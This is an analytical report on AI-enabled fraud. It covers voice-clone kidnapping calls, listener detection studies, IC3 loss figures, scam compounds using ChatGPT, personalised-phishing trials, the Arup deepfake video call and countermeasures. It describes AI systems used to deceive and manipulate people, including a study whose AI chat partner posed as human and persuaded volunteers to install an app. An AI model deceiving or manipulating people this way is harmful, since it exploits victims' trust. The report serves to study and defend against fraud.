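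Cloning is also cheap. In January 2024 a robocall in President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the audio was paid $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). In November 2026 Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a downloadable model that clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone. A technical report from January 2026 describes another model that can hold a live conversation in a cloned voice.

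Voice clones still have flaws. Sun and colleagues explain that models tend to drift towards an average voice, so a clone may sound human but lose some of what makes the speaker recognisable. Someone who knows the speaker well, such as their mother, might notice the difference even if a stranger would not.

### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and played clips to 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the typical listener said "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

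The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. The table compares their results with those of *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), a much larger experiment that repeated a 2021 online listening game with 138 newer and older speech systems. Guessing would give 50% in each column.

| Experiment | Listeners | AI voices identified | Real voices identified |
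|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Listening game, 2021 | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

Listeners in the 2026 game identified AI voices about as well as those in 2021, but this average includes many older systems. They identified only 61.3% of voices from commercial systems, which are easy for anyone to use. That is close to Barrington and colleagues' result. The game also played voices from the most deceptive systems more often, and its players were volunteers who tended to be young. Müller works for a company that sells synthetic voices.

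Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That may be true, but the two games used at least partly different recordings of real people, so harder-to-judge recordings may explain some of the decline.

Listeners did worse in smaller studies. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on the openings of scam calls, and they judged only 37.5% of the clips correctly. The AI voices were generic, not clones, and the study used only two of them and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), most listeners misjudged all five fully synthetic clips, yet average confidence across the whole test was 71.5%.

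Training is of limited help in detecting fake speech. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who were told the right answer after each clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make their judgements more accurate.

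### From the laboratory to a frightened parent

Participants in detection studies know that some of the voices are fake and give the task their full attention. A parent who hears a child crying has no such warning, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse in real life. Gohsen and colleagues tested distraction as one possible reason. They had 30 people judge newsreaders' voices while doing a light memory task and found no general drop in accuracy. However, the memory task did not recreate the distress of hearing a threat to kill one's daughter.

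Parents also have an advantage over these listeners because they know the voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well. There is little evidence on this, but Gohsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who heard a clone of a professor they knew correctly identified it only 37% of the time. A professor's voice is less familiar than a daughter's, though, and none of these experiments tested close relatives.

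Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately, and they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. A fake kidnapper leaves no time for such questions by playing a few seconds of sobbing and then taking the phone back. Sobbing may also be harder to recognise than the calm speech used in most experiments, which would help the caller whether the recording is a clone or a stranger's voice.

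The experiments show that people cannot reliably identify a caller by voice. Some parents paid after hearing a stranger's voice, so the experiments cannot establish how many more would pay after hearing a cloned voice.

### The call to Martinez

On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a Navy veteran in Martinez, California, got a call from a local number. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her statement for a Senate committee, Del Mastro (2026) recalls that a man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks. She then heard a panicked voice crying and apologising. The man said her daughter had witnessed a drug deal and that a Mexican cartel boss wanted $20,000 for her.

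The scammer kept Del Mastro on the phone for more than five hours. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that he forbade her to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. On his instructions, she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. He then said her daughter would be released at a grocery store. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she called her daughter and learned that she had been at work the whole time.

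Del Mastro is certain that she heard her daughter's voice, but reports differ on how firmly they attribute it to AI. In May, Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) called the AI "suspected", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* says that scammers "reportedly" used it. By August, ConsumerAffairs was stating as fact that the voice was an AI-generated imitation. But the public evidence for a clone is that Del Mastro recognized the voice, and the police were still investigating in October.

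That is weak evidence, because Valerie Sobel was just as sure in 2015, when the callers were using a generic recording. The caller may have asked about panic attacks because he had researched the family, in which case he could also have found a recording of the daughter. Or he may have been guessing, and the question prepared Del Mastro to hear her daughter in any panicked voice. A clone is plausible but unproven. A recording of the call, files on a seized phone or a cloning company's records could show whether the caller used one.

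Police were more specific in another case, saying that scammers had used AI to clone a sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*). Officials are easier to imitate than most people because they often speak in public.

### Faked photographs and saved contacts

Scammers can also fake visual evidence. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who text a family, claim to have kidnapped a relative and send an altered photo or video as proof that the person is alive. They start with pictures from social media or other public sources. The altered image may lack the relative's tattoo or scar, or show the wrong body proportions. Some criminals send it in a message that soon disappears, so the family has little time to look for mistakes.

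The warning does not mention AI, and ordinary editing software could produce such pictures. It also gives no number of cases, so it shows that the method exists but not whether it is common.

In November 2026 the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation warned that callers may fake both a relative's number and voice, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026). A familiar name on the screen makes an imperfect voice easier to believe.

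### Small counts and large surveys

Distress scams account for a tiny share of reported fraud losses. The table compares them with broader totals. The 2024 distress figures come from CyberScoop, the survey figures from Arshad, and the rest from IC3.

| What is counted | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency and grandparent scams, 2024 | 357 complaints | $2.7 million |
| Distress scams, 2025 | Not given | Just over $5 million |
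| All AI-related complaints, 2025 | 22,364 complaints | $893 million |
| All complaints, 2025 | 1,008,597 complaints | $20.9 billion |
| Gallup survey of US adults, all scams, 2025 | 15 million people | $68 billion |

Victims claimed $5 million in losses to distress scams in 2025, about $1 in every $4,000 of the losses reported to IC3. It is unclear whether all of these scams involved AI. IC3 gives the figure in its report's chapter on AI, right after describing voice cloning, but describes it only as losses to distress scams. IC3 already had a figure for emergency scams in 2024, before it began labelling complaints as AI-related, so the 2025 figure may also include calls with ordinary human voices.

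If the two years' figures are comparable, losses nearly doubled, while losses from all complaints rose 26%. Voice cloning could have contributed, but so could publicity that encouraged more victims to report. The total is also small enough that a few large losses could have raised it noticeably. The average loss in 2024 was about $7,600, so 100 more victims would have added roughly $760,000.

The distress figure probably omits some virtual kidnappings, because IC3 may have filed them under extortion. AI-related extortion came to $2.9 million in 2025, so adding all of it would bring the total to only about $8 million.

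Many victims never report the crime. Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) estimates that the true cost of online scams is between 7 and 25 times the reported amount. Applied to the $5 million, that would be $35 million to $125 million a year. The ratio for distress scams could be higher, since people who pay nothing have little reason to contact the FBI. But distress scams would make up a large share of all losses only if victims were far less likely to report them than other frauds.

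Survey data suggest that AI-enabled scams in general are much more common than the complaints imply. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, 12% of the scams people reported involved AI or a deepfake. If each of the 15 million victims suffered one scam, 1.8 million scams involved AI, about 80 for every AI-related complaint to IC3. Under-reporting explains part of the gap. The 12% also covers every use of AI, including fake videos and written messages, so it is weak evidence of how common voice cloning is.

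Victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved. Arshad notes that the survey may therefore have missed some cases, but it may also have counted cases that involved no AI. Players in Müller and Choong's game mistook 36% of real recordings for fakes. If victims of ordinary phone scams made the same mistake as often, a survey would record many cases of AI fraud even if none had occurred.

Survey results also depend on the wording of the questions. If a question about receiving cloned calls includes "or someone you know," several respondents may report the same incident. Asking about calls gives a higher number than asking about losses.

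Some widely quoted figures come from companies that sell protection. The security firm McAfee says that three seconds of audio produced a clone with an 85% match to the original voice. That score measures similarity, not the share of relatives the clone would fool. Vendor claims can also end up in academic papers. Müller and Choong's paper, for example, cites McAfee as its source for "widespread voice-cloning phone scams".

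### How cloning changes the caller's profit

Voice cloning mainly raises the share of targets who pay, which is one of the three factors that determine fraud losses. It may do little to raise the average payment, which also depends on how much the family can send. Del Mastro's caller, for example, demanded $20,000 and got $5,400.

Cloning can also reduce the number of attempts a caller can make. The prisoners in Mexico City could dial numbers in order, but a caller who wants to use a clone has to choose a family, find a recording of one member and find another member's phone number. The table uses hypothetical figures, with each victim paying $2,000, to show how this extra work could cancel the benefit of cloning.

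| Method | Share who pay | Takings per call | Cost per call | Profit per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's scream, numbers dialled in order | 1% | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Clone, family researched by hand | 3% | $60 | $50 | $10 |
| Clone, family researched by software | 3% | $60 | $6 | $54 |
| Clone, researched by software, AI caller | 2% | $40 | $1 | $39 |

If the gang does its research by hand, using the clone triples the share of targets who pay but leaves the gang worse off. The clone becomes worthwhile when research is cheap. Teresa Murray of the US Public Interest Research Group, quoted by ThreatRoundup, says that scammers already use AI to search leaked data and public posts for family relationships and travel plans. A caller who knows that a daughter is on a flight can call her family while she can't answer her phone.

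An AI caller could matter even more, because software could run many long calls at once. In the example, it is less persuasive than a person and earns less per call, but the gang no longer needs staff for each conversation. The human caller who targeted Del Mastro spent more than five hours on him and could not threaten anyone else in that time.

Bhatti and colleagues cite experiments in which an automated phone system persuaded many people to reveal sensitive information. Keeping a terrified parent under control for hours is harder, and the gang would still need someone to collect the money. If AI callers become good at this, losses could rise because gangs could make more calls, even if voice clones became no more convincing.

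### Calling back and family passwords

The best defence is to phone the relative, however good the voice clone is. A scammer can make a daughter's number appear on her mother's phone, but if the mother dials that number, the call goes to the daughter's real phone unless someone has hijacked it. One such call exposed the fraud in Martinez, although Del Mastro made it only after she had paid.

Calling the relative back to check fails if they don't answer, and the scammer tries to prevent it by keeping the victim on the line. A second person can call or text the relative instead. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) reports that Del Mastro's husband was at breakfast with her, but the scammer sent both of them from place to place. People therefore need to decide beforehand that they will check, and who else they will contact if the relative doesn't answer.

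Families can also agree on a password that a relative must give in an emergency. This works best against a caller who poses as a grandchild, because the grandparent can ask for it. A supposed kidnapper can refuse to put the daughter back on the phone or say she is too upset to remember, and few parents would hang up just because they didn't hear the password. The password must also stay out of messages and posts that software could search.

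Neither the FBI's warning nor Tennessee's includes evidence of how often people under pressure manage to call back or ask for a password. Calling back looks more dependable because reaching the child can reassure a frightened parent, whereas a caller's failure to give the password leaves the parent in doubt.

### Detection by phone

Software is better than people at recognising artificial speech. The detector in Müller and Choong's experiment was right 94.5% of the time, though such detectors often do badly on unfamiliar speech systems. Most also analyse recordings after the event. Barrington and colleagues point out that checking live calls is technically difficult and would raise privacy concerns.

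Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms, because cloned calls are rare. If 100 calls in a million used a clone, and the detector were right 94.5% of the time for both real and cloned voices, it would flag about 95 cloned calls and about 55,000 ordinary ones. With roughly 580 false alarms for every clone caught, people would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Phone software could instead flag calls based on what the caller says, such as a ransom demand together with an order not to hang up. That combination is rare in ordinary calls. Flagging it would expose kidnappers whether they used a human scream or a cloned voice, but the software would have to monitor private conversations.

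### Consent checks and the law

Companies that sell cloning services could require proof that the speaker has agreed. Consumer Reports tested six products in March 2025, and four had no technical means of confirming consent. Users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee that many of the services neither asked the speaker to read a consent script nor collected identifying information about customers.

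Pressure on voice cloning companies has grown since. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked four of them what they were doing to stop scammers from using their products, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* (2026) reports that two senators have also introduced the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would create a federal framework against digital impersonation fraud.

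Consent checks would probably deter some casual offenders and leave records for investigators. They would be a chokepoint only if most offenders had to use a service that applied them. Offenders can avoid the checks by downloading a model that runs on a phone, because once someone has a copy, the developer can no longer check how they use it. Hidden marks in artificial speech, which a phone could detect, have the same limitation. Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to any service that doesn't add the marks.

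In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 US law that restricts artificial voices in robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them. The ruling gives regulators and state attorneys general a clearer case against mass callers. But the political consultant behind the fake Biden call received a $6 million fine even though the call went out before the ruling, so older rules could already be used against some of these calls.

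The ruling is unlikely to stop kidnapping scams, since a caller willing to commit extortion will not ask for consent. Many callers are also abroad. In April 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators "we cannot overstate how big an overseas problem this is", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026).

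## AI in investment, romance and business scams

Distress calls account for very little of the money Americans report losing to AI-related fraud. Investment scams took $632 million of the $893 million in the FBI's 2025 count. The most damaging kind is conducted mainly by text message, and the victim may chat with a supposed friend or partner for weeks before anyone mentions money.

### Inside a long investment scam

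Organised crime groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they hold trafficked workers and force them to defraud people online. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held between 2022 and 2025 with 145 people who had worked in the compounds. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews may not represent the whole industry. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found and befriended victims. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, managed the business and ran its technology.

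A scam starts with finding targets. Workers set up dating and social media profiles, send texts that seem meant for someone else, or buy advertisements. AI can write many variations of an opening message, but the message still has to reach the right people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI thought the targeted advertising did more to attract these men than the AI-written text.

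Workers also use first contact to screen people. They ask about a person's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. The fake dating service used a chatbot for part of this screening. Posing as a flirtatious receptionist, it asked men what kind of relationship they wanted and sent them on to Telegram. Herley's argument that scammers gain by putting off doubters early is weaker when software handles the conversation.

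Building trust takes the most labour, and AI has changed this stage most. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or asked it to polish their own drafts or translate them into languages such as Arabic and Spanish. A worker with poor English could therefore pose as a wealthy professional. Workers also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls.

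Few of these insiders described anything close to full automation. Some compounds were testing a system in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once, but nobody reported AI running the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

The victim then opens an account on a fake trading site, sees false profits and may be allowed to withdraw a small sum. AI saves scammers little here, because a ready-made copy of such a site already cost only a little over $200. But it can help them fake supporting evidence. In one case in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), people who joined a WhatsApp investment group saw a lively discussion between an expert and several investors. The scammers had written every part and used AI to translate the whole discussion from Chinese all at once.

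Senior staff take over to extract large payments. They press the victim to invest more, then demand invented taxes and fees before any withdrawal. Insiders said this stage was too valuable to hand to software. Gressel and colleagues list no use of AI in laundering the proceeds, which still requires accounts and cryptocurrency wallets that can receive stolen money.

AI could therefore replace at most about 260 of the 300 jobs in the Myanmar division. If the gang used the savings to find more victims, the remaining 40 or so people would have more payments to extract and launder, and the amount they could handle would limit how fast the gang could grow.

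### What AI companies have found

AI companies' own investigations mostly support the insiders' accounts. OpenAI found in 2025 that scammers were mainly adding AI to their existing methods, using it for translation, messages and social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely originated in Cambodia and was probably based in or around Poipet. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its members posed as police to demand fines. They used ChatGPT to translate conversations and to make images of forged passports and legal notices.

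The same accounts were used to record workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. Reuters (2025) spoke to three former forced labourers who had routinely used ChatGPT in compounds. One of them, Duncan Okindo, said it was the AI tool scammers used most.

Some scams are more automated. The case studies in Anthropic (2025) include a romance-scam bot and a service selling synthetic identities, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic cautions that it chose the 2026 cases because they were notable and new, so they are not typical.

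These investigations cannot show how common AI-assisted fraud is, because a company sees only the misuse it detects of its own models. It cannot see what scammers do with models they download and run themselves. Estimates of the damage are also uncertain. Messages from the dating network suggested that it was talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim.

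### What the FBI's AI figures count

In 2025, AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, and 4.3% of reported losses. The table gives IC3's figures for the main types of fraud and shares calculated from them.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
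| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| All crime types | 22,364 | $893.3m | 4.3% |

The count can be too high because IC3 applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI. For example, a fake fund might advertise a nonexistent AI trading program, and a victim who mentioned it could add to the total even if the scammers used no AI. This may partly explain why investment fraud has the largest share.

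The count also leaves out victims who never noticed any AI. Someone who spent two months talking to a worker in Myanmar would probably not know that ChatGPT had written the worker's replies. IC3 acknowledges that many investment victims do not realise how much AI may be involved.

IC3's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type is incomplete. The listed types add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves out about 40% of the complaints and 11% of the losses. IC3 also gives two figures for AI-related losses involving cryptocurrency, $659 million in one table and $742 million in another.

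The Consumer Federation of America estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times IC3's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times IC3's total. The federation's AI estimate allows for unreported fraud but adds no evidence about AI's share.

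The bigger difficulty is that criminals can use AI in a scam that would have succeeded anyway. IC3 attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to Southeast Asian groups that use forced labour. If most of those groups use ChatGPT, AI played some part in billions of dollars of losses. But nobody can tell from complaints how much of that money victims would have kept without AI.

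### Phishing with and without AI

Researchers can isolate AI's effect by sending some people AI-written messages and others human-written ones. The largest trial of personalised phishing so far, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), emailed 7,741 people at a university as part of the university's security training. For the personalised AI emails, software searched the web for each person's address, summarised what it found and used the summary to write the message.

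| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

The advantage in the newer trial came from personalisation, as AI did not make the generic email more persuasive. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment with about 9,000 university employees, also found AI-written phishing about as effective as phishing written by people. With AI, each personalised email cost about 3 cents and took 45 seconds of computing, while a person needed about seven minutes.

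At 3 cents an email and a 10% click rate, emails written by software cost 30 cents per click. If a human writer earned $10 an hour, each click would cost about $5, even with the human's much higher success rate. A criminal trying to get into one particular company might still pay for the human, but one who wants as many victims as possible would choose the software.

The trial could understate what criminals can achieve. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the institute behind the research, notes that the models were simple and that recipients had already had security training. On the other hand, the university let the emails bypass its spam filter. This mattered less than it might seem, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. However, a filter might catch more emails from a criminal's server if the server had a worse reputation, and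 several more steps must follow a click before anyone loses money.

More personal information did not always make phishing more effective. People with the most material online clicked less often than others, apparently because the software turned rich profiles into vaguer emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when 180 American workers rated phishing emails that AI had written about their own jobs. With each extra level of personal detail, the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28%, but details that were wrong or out of place made them suspicious. The participants knew that every email was fake, so their answers do not predict real clicks.

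In a smaller experiment, phishing emails written by AI did as well as those written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), first released as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), tested four kinds of email on 101 people. The click rate was 54% for both expert-written and fully automated emails, 56% when a person could correct the AI's work, and 12% for a control group. With only about 25 people in each group, one more click would move a rate by around four percentage points. The AI may have matched the experts because the models were better than those in the university trial, or just by chance.

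In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. Reporters had picked the emails as the most convincing from several dozen, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked on them. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI-written phishing works better than phishing written by people.

### A week of conversation

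Long scams depend on trust, which researchers cannot measure with a single email. Gressel and colleagues therefore had 22 volunteers chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system that made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scam manuals but kept the conversations platonic.

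On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people), compared with 18% (about four) for the human. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and chatting was part of their normal work. A worker in a scam compound has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is much easier than handing over one's savings. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out.

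The experiment still shows that software can keep up a false friendship for a week and can be at least as engaging as a person. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. No one has tested whether AI could persuade someone to invest $100,000, and scam compounds have so far kept that task for their best people.

### Business fraud and the Arup call

The best-known business case dates from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped doubting the request after a video call with what appeared to be several familiar colleagues. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

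That one fraud cost nearly as much as all the AI-related BEC that American victims reported in 2025. Those 135 complaints averaged $224,000 in losses, compared with $123,000 for BEC in general. The higher average does not show that AI makes a given fraud more profitable. Victims may be more likely to notice and mention AI when it appears in a video call than when it has improved the grammar of an email, and criminals may put more effort into larger thefts.

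The Arup fraud depended on both a convincing call and a company that would release the money based on one. A second approval, or calling the finance chief back on a known number, could have stopped it however good the fakes were.

### How much fraud has AI added?

Losses reported to IC3 rose 26% in 2025, but they were growing fast before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022.

| Year | Losses reported to IC3 | Change on previous year |
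|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Neither percentage growth nor dollar growth shows a sharp break after ChatGPT's release. Percentage growth has since been slower, while the average annual increase has been slightly larger, at about $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion before.

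The FTC collects its own reports, some of them about the same frauds. The losses reported to it rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The 2025 total was nearly 430% higher than in 2020 and included $7.9 billion lost to investment scams.

Other changes help explain the growth. Cryptocurrency lets a victim send a large sum abroad without going through a bank that might stop the transfer. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to IC3 in 2025 and for roughly half of that year's increase in losses. Trafficking gave the gangs a large workforce before AI was much use to them. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in four countries.

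Social media gave scammers a cheap way to find people. They can use the same advertising tools as ordinary businesses to select people by age, interests and shopping habits. Reported losses to scams that began on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020 (FTC, *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*, 2026). Americans lost $2.1 billion to these scams in 2025, including $1.1 billion to investment scams (The Next Web, *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025*). Even so, scams that began on social media account for only about a seventh of the growth in the FTC's total for reported fraud losses since 2020.

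The strongest argument that AI has had a large effect starts with how widely the compounds use it. Most of their work is writing messages, and AI removes the language barrier, speeds up replies and may build trust better than a tired worker with a script. Nobody has measured how much more productive AI makes the gangs, but if the gain were 20%, AI would account for about $1.2 billion of the $7.2 billion in cryptocurrency investment fraud, more than IC3's whole AI-related total. Even a 5% gain would account for about $340 million.

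AI may have had only a small effect because it mostly does work the gangs could already get done. Workers had scripts and translation software before ChatGPT, and compound operators still found forced labour cheaper than automation. OpenAI described the change as "evolution, not revolution" and later stood by that judgement, according to WPTV. Some types of fraud that AI should make easier have grown little or shrunk. Losses to business email compromise barely rose between 2023 and 2025, and British losses to criminals posing as banks or police fell by more than half from 2021 to 2025.

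Defences may have hidden some of AI's effect on those frauds, but the evidence up to 2025 better supports the view that the effect was small. Losses took off too early for AI to have started the rise, and the insiders describe AI as a tool that helps workers, who still run the scams. AI's role could grow quickly if running a model becomes cheaper than holding a worker captive, or if police raids make compounds harder to operate.

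### Using AI for defence

AI can also recognise scams. Alongside the experiment with 101 people, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 381 emails. It classified 97.25% correctly and did not mistake any legitimate email for phishing. It did far better than the university's spam filter, although the two were tested on different emails. The sample was also too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, an office worker who gets 100 emails a day could have about one genuine message wrongly flagged daily.

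Long scams are harder to detect from their text. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them. Messages asking about someone's day are harmless, and the fraud becomes visible only when the scammer recommends a trading site.

A chatbot can give a second opinion on a possible scam, but only to people who are already suspicious enough to ask. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. This comparison makes the company look better than it should, because one scammer's session may produce messages for many victims and OpenAI can count only the misuse it finds.

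The FBI's Operation Level Up identifies victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud while the scam is still running and warns them. In 2025 it reached 3,780 people, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed, according to PPC Land. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, though nobody can know exactly how much more the victims would have sent.

Platforms can act earlier by refusing the advertisement or closing the fake profile. PPC Land reports that Google suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024 with the help of AI, and that reports of deepfake scam advertisements fell 90% after the company changed its rules on impersonating celebrities. But scam advertisements earn platforms money. Reuters reported that Meta internally projected that up to 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from them.

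Banks use software to look for suspicious messages and unusual payments. BMO, a North American bank, blocks between 150,000 and 200,000 phishing emails to its staff each month. Payment checks have an advantage over text filters because a scammer can rewrite a message in seconds but still needs the victim to move money. These checks work less well when the victim first sends the money to their own cryptocurrency account, because the bank sees only a transfer between a customer's own accounts.

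## What reduced the earlier waves, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Seven of the ten waves in the table fell to half their peak or lower, over periods of one to about ten years. The other three have not fallen that far. One of the seven, phone fraud in Japan by callers posing as relatives, later grew far beyond its earlier peak in new forms.

The start dates are approximate, and the measure differs by row: thefts for British cars, insurance claims for Hyundai and Kia, spam per wanted message, number of robocalls, and money lost for the rest.

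| Wave | What opened the opportunity | Years from start to peak | Years from peak to half | Defence that mattered | Coverage when losses turned | Who bore the loss | Who controlled the defence | Where offenders went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car theft, England and Wales | Cars that started without a key | 30 or more | About 10 | Immobiliser | Under 5%; about half when the fall steepened | Owners, insurers | Car makers | Older cars, stolen keys, perhaps motorcycles |
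| Hyundai and Kia theft, US | Videos of an old weakness | About 3 | About 1 | Software update | Unknown; 41% of Hyundais 18 months later | Owners, insurers | Car makers, owners | Unclear |
| Phone cloning, US | Phones that broadcast their identity | About 12 | About 2 | Network checks, authentication | About 30% of handsets; every phone on some networks | Carriers | Carriers | Smaller markets, subscription fraud |
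| Email spam | Almost free messages | About 8 | About 3 | Filters | High | Recipients, email providers | Email providers | Phishing, perhaps business email fraud |
| Counterfeit cards, UK | Magnetic stripe | Unclear | 8 at most | Chip | High in Britain, partial abroad | Banks, then shops without chip terminals | Banks, shops | Abroad, online |
| Online card fraud, UK | Payment by card number alone | About 20 | Not yet | Risk scoring, authentication | Unknown | Shops, banks | Banks, shops | Passcodes, digital wallets |
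| Redirected bank transfers, UK | Instant payment with no name check | Unclear | 4 | Name checks, warnings | Largest banks | Victims, banks | Banks | Perhaps trusted-payee scams |
| Trusted-payee scams, UK | Instant payment, online sellers and adverts | No peak yet | Not yet | None strong enough so far | – | Victims, banks | Banks, platforms | Payments abroad |
| False-relative calls and related fraud, Japan | Untraceable phones and bank accounts | About 1 | 5, then a new rise | Phone and account rules, arrests | Unknown | Victims | Phone companies, banks, police | Couriers, false police calls |
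| Robocalls, US | Cheap internet calls, false numbers | No clear peak | Not yet | Call signing, blocking | – | People who answer | Phone companies | Rented numbers, foreign routes |

### Protection that nobody has to switch on

Immobilisers and card chips work without any effort from the owner, while defences that rely on people's habits do much worse. Brown describes a test in Plymouth, England, in which researchers tried the doors, boots and windows of 1,000 cars before a publicity campaign on car security and another 1,000 afterwards. They found 19% of cars insecure before the campaign and 19.2% after. The Hyundai and Kia update had a milder form of the same weakness, because owners had to get it installed and then remember to lock the car with the fob.

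Redirected bank transfers are an exception. Customers can ignore the warning from a name check, yet losses halved in four years. But unlike a poster telling customers to be careful, the check appears automatically and gives them new information just before they pay.

### A step that offenders cannot replace

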